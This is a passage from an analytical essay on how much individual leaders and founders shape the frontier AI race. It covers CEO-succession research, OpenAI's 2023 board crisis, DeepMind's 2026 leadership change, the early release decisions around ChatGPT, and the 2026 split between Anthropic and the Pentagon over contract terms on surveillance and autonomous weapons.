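| Quigley and Graffin's repetition | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, adjusted for the number of variables | 13.0% | 0.0% |
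| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Chance alone would produce a figure close to the 11.0 percent. The sample had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms, so the analysis could fit 2,228 extra numbers to 20,348 yearly results. Fitting that many numbers to pure noise should "explain" about 2,228/20,348 of the variation, or 10.9 percent. The last two methods correct for this, and Quigley and Graffin seem to be right that a real effect remains.

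They are right, at least if luck is independent from one year to the next. Fitza (2017) answered in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from chance, whatever method one uses. For example, if a company has the same chief executive throughout the five years that a hit product sells, no adjustment for the number of variables can show whether he deserves the credit. This dispute doesn't affect the studies of deaths and hospital stays, because they don't rely on separating luck from skill in this way.

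### Insiders, outsiders and founders

Gautam Mukunda, then at Harvard Business School, argued in his book *Indispensable* that whether successors resemble their predecessors depends on how they reached the top. Over a long career inside an organization, each round of promotion filters out people who do not fit, so those who remain are competent and much alike. The Drucker Institute's *A Great Leader, Filtered Or Unfiltered* gives the example of Jack Welch, the celebrated head of General Electric. On Mukunda's view, if Welch had not been there, another executive would have done very similar things.

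In *Enter the Presidents*, a chapter of the book, Mukunda predicts that leaders who skip the filter will tend to have more impact and vary more in performance than leaders who pass through it, so they may be far worse than the person who would otherwise have had the job. The Harvard Gazette (2012) noted that the influential leaders he discusses range from Abraham Lincoln to Adolf Hitler.

Mukunda tested the theory on American presidents, which required him to judge how much each one mattered. Fortune's review, *Does experience really count for leaders?* (2012), doubted some of these judgments, such as his view that Thomas Jefferson's part in the Louisiana Purchase was "minimal". The theory is plausible, but its main evidence depends on the accuracy of his historical judgments.

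Founders are about as unfiltered as leaders can be, since nobody promoted them. Kavukcuoglu, who spent 13 years at DeepMind before taking charge of it, is thoroughly filtered. Mukunda's theory would predict that he runs the lab much as another senior Google executive would, and that a different founder might have built a very different OpenAI or Anthropic. But the industry also selects against founders who oppose building frontier models, so founders may differ in most respects and still agree about whether to train the next model.

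### From Danish firms to frontier labs

Several of these findings suggest that the head of a frontier lab matters more than most bosses. Bennedsen and colleagues found large effects in fast-growing firms, in industries with highly educated employees, and in firms where power is concentrated, such as those without boards. The labs fit the first two descriptions, and those whose founders control the votes come close to the third. Jones and Olken's findings on autocrats support the same conclusion. Dessein and Santos offer a possible reason in *Managerial Style and Attention*. In their theory, managers in a complex environment use their limited attention in ways that magnify small differences in expertise, so similar people can end up running companies very differently.

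The effect may not hold in larger firms. An earlier version of the Norwegian study, Becker and Hvide's *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), used 205 deaths and found no effect in the largest fifth of firms, those with more than about eight employees. Becker and Hvide suspected that these firms were too varied for an effect to show up. Even if they were right, findings from firms this small may not apply to a lab with thousands of employees.

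These researchers measured sales, profits and growth, but the question about AI leaders is mostly how careful they are. A new chief executive might double a lab's profits without changing a single safety test, or change the tests without affecting profits. Jones and Olken also looked at inflation, which changed when autocrats died, and at wars, where they saw no unusual change. They warn that wars may be too rare for their method to detect an effect. Decisions to halt the training of a frontier model are rare too, and there are only five companies to observe.

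A leader can also be irreplaceable to his company but quite replaceable to everyone else, because competitors may gain what the company loses. If a Norwegian founder's customers moved to a competitor after he died, his firm suffered badly, but the customers may hardly have noticed.

Death also removes a leader completely, whereas a dismissed chief executive can work for somebody else and take people with him.

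### OpenAI, November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

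Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and was soon trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Two months earlier, Shear had written that if AI was developing at a speed of ten, it should slow to one or two. The directors also reportedly approached Amodei about merging Anthropic with OpenAI and running the combined company, and he declined.

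Within hours Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Microsoft also had jobs for their colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him.

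One reading is that Altman had proved irreplaceable. The directors tried two successors in five days, and neither could hold the company together. Nine out of ten employees said they would rather leave than work there without him, so they evidently didn't think another boss would be as good.

The other reading is that investors and staff overruled a board that was trying to use its judgment. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, and dismissing the chief executive was the greatest power they had. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost many of them a fortune. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave credible, because they would still have a salary and access to computing power. On this view, the employees may have been defending the company's value as much as they were defending Altman.

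Both readings can be true, and the second helps to explain the first. Unlike the Norwegian founders, who had died, Altman could take the company's staff with him, and this was part of what made him hard to replace.

Altman's dismissal involved more than a conflict between cautious directors and a reckless chief executive. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed it for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that it followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which, if true, would mean that the breakdown of trust was partly about safety.

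The crisis provides little evidence about the successor claim. Murati and Shear each led OpenAI for about two days, so nobody knows what the company would have done under either of them. Shear's stated views make it unlikely that he would have made the same choices as Altman. But if 700 employees had moved to Microsoft and continued their work there, his caution would have made little difference to AI development.

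Altman's power to survive his dismissal in 2023 may have depended on wanting roughly what his supporters wanted. His wishes fitted those of investors and of employees with shares to sell. If the directors had dismissed him for refusing to release a finished model, Microsoft would have had much less reason to rescue him, and the employees less reason to follow him. The episode therefore doesn't show how secure he would have been as the cautious party.

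### Google DeepMind, August 2026

Google's change of leadership was far quieter. In messages Google published on August 5, 2026, Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas, was close, and that he had decided to hand over daily operations to concentrate on the big picture. Pichai wrote that they had long discussed such a role, and that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on work outside the company.

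*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports a less flattering account from employees. The lab's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release dates, and engineers blamed the company for neglecting AI's ability to write code. One employee said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Several saw the change as a shift of power from DeepMind's London office to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied this and said that the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. It is not publicly known whether Hassabis made the change by choice or at Google's urging, and both accounts may be partly true.

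Much of the handover had already happened. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported 14 months earlier that Kavukcuoglu had become chief AI architect and would report directly to Pichai. Martin Peers, in The Information's *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that the news didn't mean much because Kavukcuoglu was the one actually running DeepMind day to day.

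Investors seem to have disagreed. Alphabet's shares fell by around 5 percent, Nolan reported. But on the same day, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three other well-known researchers to start a company. Google said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). We can't tell from the share price which move worried investors.

Neither Pichai nor Hassabis announced any change in safety policy. The most visible changes in what Google allows had come while Hassabis was still chief executive. In February 2025 the company dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees sent Pichai a letter asking for a change of course.

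Of the AI cases, this one best supports the successor claim. A long-serving insider who already had much of the job took over, and policy apparently did not change. The lack of change may also mean that Hassabis had limited control over such policies to begin with, in which case the relevant leader is Pichai, who has not been replaced. Dean hinted at the pressures of a company like Google when he told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in a company's financial interest.

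A few months is too short a time to judge with confidence. Google said it had already begun training its next model, Gemini 4, when Kavukcuoglu took over, so the first releases under him are weak evidence of his own choices.

Hassabis now has more time for public questions but less authority over the lab. In September he backed Amodei's plan for a coordinated slowdown, saying that the details needed work but "the direction is correct" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). If Google does slow down, the order will have to come from Kavukcuoglu or Pichai.

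## Would the race have gone the same way without particular founders?

Kavukcuoglu took over a lab that already existed, whereas founders decide whether a company should exist at all. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic changed little if other people were about to start much the same companies. Otherwise, they may have changed a great deal, including the number of companies now racing.

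### Discoveries that come in pairs

The case for inevitability comes from the history of science. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is.

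The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, named two such preconditions. The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and enough researchers must be paying attention to the problem. Two years earlier he had made the stronger claim that all discoveries are in principle multiple, even those that only one person seems to have made. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work, gives his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings stayed unknown after his death until other scientists rediscovered them. But Merton also thought that one genius does the work of "a considerable array" of other scientists, so without the genius the discovery would still come but might come later.

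AI meets both of Merton's conditions. The labs buy similar chips and train on much the same public text. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2020, OpenAI researchers, including Amodei, published scaling laws that any reader could use to predict how much a model would improve with more data and computing power.

Lists of famous coincidences show only that simultaneous discovery happens, not how often. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews attempts to measure its frequency. In structural biology, where teams deposit their results in a shared database before publication, about 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02 percent of successful US patent applications. Important ideas attract more people, so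 Clancy also considers a 10 percent chance each year that somebody else makes the discovery. The table extends his calculations.

| Yearly chance that someone else makes the discovery | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 60% | 27 years |
| 10% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 50% | under 0.01% | 1 year |

If the chance of a discovery is 10 percent a year, somebody will very probably make it within two decades, but the world may easily wait six years for it. So a founder may have brought a discovery forward by years even if someone else would eventually have made it. The bottom row is probably closer to the truth for large language models since 2020, because so many well-funded companies have been reading the same papers. It is much less obviously right for 2010. Clancy thinks the fragile ideas are those whose importance people recognize only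 afterward, because few people are working on them at the time.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, are more confident. They studied 12,564 influential papers that had displaced earlier work, and counted papers as siblings if they displaced the same predecessor. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, each reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s. They found more very large groups of siblings than they would expect if each discovery resulted from many small, independent chances. They concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable, although funding and infrastructure shape how and when they happen.

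Large groups could also form because researchers follow one another, which would make them weaker evidence of inevitability. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, and Google published a similar model, BERT, four months later. Google's researchers had read OpenAI's paper and compared their model with GPT, so the two were not independent discoveries. The founding of the labs raises the same difficulty. Three companies with similar aims were founded in eleven years, but this is weaker evidence of inevitability if the later founders were responding to the earlier companies.

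### DeepMind, 2010

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, an aim that most AI researchers then considered fanciful. An online *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, describes Hassabis as seeing himself as both a pure scientist and Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science-fiction novel whose decisions settle a war between species. The reviewer suspects that these ambitions conflict. Both suggest that Hassabis does not think of himself as replaceable.

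DeepMind's founders expected to need a wealthy parent company, and they tried to limit in advance what it could do. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly accepted two conditions: no military use of DeepMind's technology, and an ethics board to oversee it.

Neither condition lasted. DeepMind declined to reveal who sat on the ethics board. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the lab had failed to win more independence from Google. According to TechYes, the Journal's reporter added that a different board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. DeepMind replied that it still had operational autonomy. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's other AI lab, to speed up its answer to ChatGPT. Alex Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he fought the April 2026 Pentagon agreement from inside the company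 and lost, and that Hassabis insisted afterward that Google's AI principles "haven't changed."

Google would have been a serious competitor without DeepMind. It had started Google Brain in 2011, and every large technology company wanted such a lab after a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. So DeepMind's founders probably had less effect on whether Google raced than on how strong it looked. Their sale to Google took an independent company out of the race, but it also gave Google a second first-rate lab, which worried people in California.

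### OpenAI, 2015

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anybody could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and hoped to hire many of the 50 best people in the field, pay them as a startup would, and use a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

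Altman's argument is an early form of the claim that a rival company will build AI anyway. But even if nobody can stop AI, somebody may be able to delay it, and a new lab that wants to beat Google has to go faster than Google. Altman compared a world in which Google built AI first with one in which a nonprofit did, but he left out the possibility that both would exist and each would hurry because of the other.

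The founders did plan restraints. In another 2015 email, which TechYes describes in a list of court exhibits, Altman suggested that whoever ran the team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board" and mentioned a letter calling for regulation. Musk replied, "Agree on all." That November, in an email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity." Altman later became chief executive and also sat on the board.

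OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk, who donated $38 million, wanted control of its planned for-profit arm. The other founders refused, and he left the board in 2018. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that they felt no single person should control artificial general intelligence. OpenAI created the for-profit arm in 2019 and took investment from Microsoft, and by the spring of 2026 it was worth $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

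These details come from the lawsuit that Musk filed in 2024, accusing Altman and his colleagues of betraying the charity he had funded. He asked the court to remove Altman, undo the for-profit structure and, as Fortune (2026) reported, direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found on May 18, 2026, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach.

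Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the case ended before the jurors could weigh whether OpenAI kept its founding promises, so the verdict doesn't settle that question. The testimony also needs some care, since Altman was defending his job and Musk owned a competitor. The emails from 2015 are better evidence of what the founders believed, because they weren't written for a jury.

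Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Altman had not mentioned this problem in his first email. Musk's lawyers were paying Russell $5,000 an hour, although he had been warning about AI for years before that.

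OpenAI clearly added a competitor to the race, but some of its best researchers, such as Ilya Sutskever, came from Google, so at first it also weakened Google. It had a larger effect through the people who left. Seven of its leaders founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023. The attempt to keep Google from building advanced AI first helped create three more competitors, including OpenAI itself.

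### Anthropic, 2021

Before he left OpenAI, Dario Amodei was its vice president of research and had led much of the work on GPT-3, so he knew better than almost anyone how to build a large language model. He and the other founders thought that a company at the frontier could develop safety methods, show that careful practice was commercially possible, and influence competitors and the law. Amodei (2026) sets out this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he recalls that people used to talk about AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says he rejected this picture because the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI.

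Amodei does not regard himself as replaceable. His argument depends on two compatible beliefs: that AI is more or less inevitable, since otherwise it would be safer not to build it, and that its builders make a large difference to how it goes.

A founder may also affect when AI arrives. The events of 2022 suggest that a careful company can influence the timing even by not releasing its product.

### ChatGPT, November 2022

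In the autumn of 2022, at least three companies had capable chatbots that they were not offering to the general public. Google had announced LaMDA in May 2021 but let outsiders try it only in a limited test app. Its executives worried that a chatbot would make things up and damage Google's reputation. They also had a commercial reason for caution, because a chatbot that answers questions directly could take business from search advertising, which funds the rest of the company.

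Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in early 2022 and, by its own later account, held it back for safety research, Inside Retail reported. In February 2026 Amodei gave a broader reason on a podcast. He said Anthropic worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely, according to NDTV. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as calling the decision "very commercially expensive." It probably was, but he could hardly have known how much it would cost in early 2022, when nobody had yet shown that a chatbot could attract a huge audience.

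OpenAI, the third company, nearly held back too. Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot that fall to concentrate on specialized products, according to a Forbes report quoted in Willison (2025). They changed their minds in November, after those products failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a burst of activity. Inside Retail reports that OpenAI had considered launching an assistant in March 2023 with GPT-4, its next model, until rumors of Anthropic's project spurred Altman to act in mid-November. In a history published by TechYes (2024), two members of the team credit John Schulman, a co-founder, with the deciding vote. He agreed with Altman that people should have the technology quickly, though some colleagues had wanted to wait for something more polished.

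The accounts disagree about who decided to launch on November 30 and what prompted the decision, but in all of them a few people could have decided differently. It would be hard to find a structural force that required a launch on that date.

OpenAI's staff also didn't foresee how popular ChatGPT would be. Some of them bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted in Willison (2023). It had a million users within five days. The underlying technology was not new, and Fortune compared the launch to those of the iPod and the iPhone, which also had forerunners that few people remember. So a popular chatbot was the kind of idea Clancy calls fragile, one whose importance was much clearer afterward than before.

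The 2015 safeguard, which required the board's consent for technologies that could endanger humanity, played no part in the release of ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening without any communication to the board, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Zilis was not a neutral witness, because she has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT did not endanger humanity and so never needed the board's consent. But then management would decide which technologies are dangerous enough for the board to hear about.

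Until November, the companies had been in something like the assurance game described earlier. Each had its own reasons to wait, and lost little by waiting as long as the others waited too. Then OpenAI came to believe a rumor that Anthropic was about to stop waiting. If Amodei's account of his motives is right, the rumor may well have been wrong about Anthropic's plans, and OpenAI was racing a company that was trying not to race. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race, partly because OpenAI could not see it.

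### How many months did the release move the field?

OpenAI's alternative plan was to wait for GPT-4 before releasing ChatGPT. It released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, so waiting would have delayed ChatGPT by about three and a half months. Anthropic released Claude on the same day as GPT-4.

The true figure could be smaller. Character.AI, a startup run by two former Google engineers who had worked on LaMDA, had opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, and it or some other product might have become popular that winter. The figure could also be larger, because Google and Anthropic were both reluctant to go first and might have waited for some time if OpenAI had not released its chatbot.

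Launching ChatGPT later would also not necessarily have delayed the next generation of AI. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, so the release did not hasten that model. It did change how other companies behaved. Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks. Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and in March Google opened Bard, which was built on LaMDA, to the public. Google had kept LaMDA from general use for about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and dropped that policy less than four months afterward.

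If GPT-4 would have set off the same rush in March, then ChatGPT only moved the boom forward by three or four months. Investment would otherwise have grown at the same pace from a later start, and the founders would have had only a small effect on timing. But the early release may have made the rush more intense, for example because Google had to respond before it was ready and never became as cautious again. In that case the time gained would have grown every year, and an estimate of three and a half months would be too low. The early release may also have made the rush less intense, because without it the public would have met a stronger chatbot in March with no warning, and rivals might have panicked more.

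The first possibility is the most likely, since GPT-4 was much better than the model behind the original ChatGPT and hardly anyone could have ignored it. In that case, a few months is a reasonable estimate, though it could be much longer.

Amodei's decision to hold back Claude may have changed when the race began by more than Altman's decision to launch ChatGPT. If Claude was good enough to catch on in the spring of 2022, releasing it then would have started the race at least six months earlier. Nobody knows whether it was good enough. But anyone who says the race was bound to begin when it did has to explain why these two decisions, which pushed its start in opposite directions, made no difference.

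### Is the world safer because Anthropic exists?

In November 2026 Amodei restated Anthropic's founding belief that, by operating responsibly, it could make the total risk from AI lower than if it did not exist. He says the company's record supports this strategy, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also argues for a race to the top, in which one firm's good practices push its rivals to match them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But he concedes that Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it leads them, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

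Critics answer that the concession is bigger than he makes it sound. Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, blamed a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, which could not have happened without Anthropic. If rumors about Anthropic's chatbot contributed to ChatGPT being released earlier, the company had already helped speed up the field by the end of 2022, before it had sold any subscriptions. Its commercial success since then has given OpenAI and Google far stronger reasons to hurry.

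Amodei can reply that the others would have raced anyway. After ChatGPT, Google and OpenAI already feared each other, and a third competitor adds less pressure than a second. This is a good reply about the present, but it makes his other claim harder to defend, because he has to explain why a third company adds little pressure to go faster but a lot of pressure to be careful.

He might say that rivals already had every reason to hurry and few reasons to take care, so one careful company affects their caution more than their speed. That could be right, depending on how much the others have copied from Anthropic and whether the copied practices reduce risk by more than the lost time increases it.

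The comparison with a world without Anthropic is also imprecise, because it depends on what its founders would have done instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more cautious, faster, or both. They might also have strengthened the board's position in 2023, when most of the staff sided with Altman. If they had gone to universities or governments, the industry would have lost some of the people who knew best how to train large models. Anthropic looks most useful compared with a world in which OpenAI keeps their skills but not their caution, and least useful compared with one in which they use their knowledge to help governments regulate AI.

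Earlier founders' attempts to keep their labs different from ordinary competitors give reason for doubt. DeepMind's founders relied on conditions of sale and OpenAI's on a nonprofit board, and both protections weakened as the technology became valuable. Anthropic's founders have tried to do better with a trust and a majority of the votes, but their reasoning resembles Altman's 2015 email. Amodei says authoritarian states must not build AI first, whereas Altman's concern was Google, and he thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but its founders would have to reach that conclusion, and they started the company because they believed AI could be built safely.

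## When one company refuses a customer, does another step in?

Anthropic's founders say they will give up business for their principles, and in February 2026 they gave up the Pentagon as a customer. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. Within hours of the break, OpenAI had its own deal with the department. This is an unusually clean test of the claim that a rival will step in, because the same customer went straight to another supplier for much the same product.

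### What the two sides wanted

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI got agreements with the same ceiling that summer, but defense and intelligence agencies had already been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post by Mowshowitz that is sympathetic to Anthropic, Claude was still the only large language model running on classified networks in early March 2026.

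Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its rules for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't seem troubled by these two restrictions at first, since it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both were in force.

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put such a clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

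In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for his objections on surveillance and weapons. On surveillance, he thought the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he considered present-day models too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to make them more reliable.

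The Pentagon argued first that decisions about military operations belong to elected officials and the officers under them, who answer for those operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, also worried that the military might need a supplier's permission in the middle of a fight. He told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for any exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. The Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and so saw no need for a supplier to forbid it.

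Someone can share Amodei's fears about surveillance and still dislike the idea of a chief executive settling the matter in a contract. Anthropic answered that it was only declining to sell something. The Pentagon was free to buy from another company, and Amodei offered to help it switch.

How good this answer is depends on how replaceable Anthropic was. If several companies could do the work, its terms amounted to an ordinary refusal to sell, but if only Claude would do, they were closer to the veto that Hegseth complained of. Hegseth suggested both that Anthropic was replaceable and that it wasn't. On February 24 he told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from," but then threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national security requires. Alternatively, he threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei pointed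 out that the first threat implied Claude was essential, while the second implied its maker was a danger.

### A deal within hours

Hegseth did have another vendor. The New York Times reported on February 23, the day before that meeting, that xAI had already signed an agreement and Google was close to one (cited by Common Dreams). xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard. Musk had long opposed making "new tools for killing people," according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026).

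Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27. Amodei refused on Thursday, and his company said the Pentagon's latest wording made "virtually no progress" on its two exceptions, Fortune (2026) reported. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had adopted some of Anthropic's language. But Anthropic feared that officials could still set the limits aside whenever they thought it necessary. For example, according to Mowshowitz, the Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable an AI system "as appropriate," and Anthropic's lawyers considered that phrase a loophole.

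At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

Altman announced OpenAI's agreement late that evening. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had been negotiating since Wednesday, so the replacement was under way before Anthropic had given its final answer.

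OpenAI said it signed because the military needed strong models and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the labs. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and said it had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. It also stood to gain a rival's customer, on the same day it announced $110 billion in new investment. These motives are compatible, and Mowshowitz, who criticizes the deal, believes Altman really was trying to de-escalate. But by signing, Altman weakened Anthropic's position, because the Pentagon then had little reason to compromise. He later conceded that he had rushed. OpenAI also believed antitrust law barred it from comparing terms with Anthropic, so it signed without knowing exactly what its competitor had turned down.

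Google signed its own agreement in April, and in May the Pentagon announced deals with several more companies, among them Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

### Did the terms change, or only the supplier?

OpenAI claimed that its contract had more guardrails than Anthropic's. It published some of the wording on February 28 and a revision on March 2, after a weekend of public criticism.

| | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
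|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms | No mass domestic surveillance, even where it is legal | No lethal autonomous warfare with present models |
| OpenAI, February 28 | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, within existing law | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human |
| OpenAI, March 2 | No intentional domestic surveillance, including through purchased data; no use by the NSA and similar agencies without a new agreement | No published change |

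OpenAI accepted a much weaker limit on autonomous weapons than Anthropic had asked for. The limit applies only where a law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, and the Pentagon's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without banning autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the deal excludes fully autonomous weapons in practice, because they would need a model on board and its models run only in the cloud. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks this makes no difference because the military would run the models for such weapons from the cloud anyway.

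The refusal may have changed the terms on surveillance. The February wording left out purchased data, Amodei's central example in his public statement, but the March wording covers it explicitly. Mowshowitz, relying partly on private sources, reports that the last obstacle in Anthropic's talks was the Pentagon's insistence on analyzing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. So within days the Pentagon either gave OpenAI what it had refused to give Anthropic, or accepted a clause that it did not expect to prevent such analysis.

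Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, explained how the second possibility could work. He also helps lead a political group that Anthropic funds, but his argument can be checked against the text. The clause refers to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which "surveillance" roughly means intercepting communications. A government lawyer could therefore argue that searching purchased location records isn't surveillance. The clause also forbids "tracking" and "monitoring," but those words suggest something continuous. In Carson's example, the lawyer would still allow a single search for people who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York. Even so, Carson thought the new language was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith.

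OpenAI has a better argument about enforcement. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores recorded by the filter on its special government models, and the filter could not block anything. OpenAI says it runs and updates its own filters and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also had filters and engineers on site, but Lin's findings suggest that those filters gave it little control. OpenAI may therefore have accepted weaker promises in return for a better chance of noticing if the Pentagon broke them. The contract wording OpenAI published does not cover its filters, so outsiders have to take its word about them.

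On balance, the supplier changed much more than the terms did. The Pentagon got its "all lawful purposes" clause and in exchange accepted a restriction on purchased data that it might never have put in writing if Anthropic had signed quietly.

### Eight months to replace a model

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon nearly eight months, even though its leaders badly wanted it done. When OpenAI signed, neither its models nor xAI's were ready for classified networks. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In September, Michael said the move was about 90 percent complete, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon stopped using Claude more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, according to Qué!'s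 *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), published on October 20.

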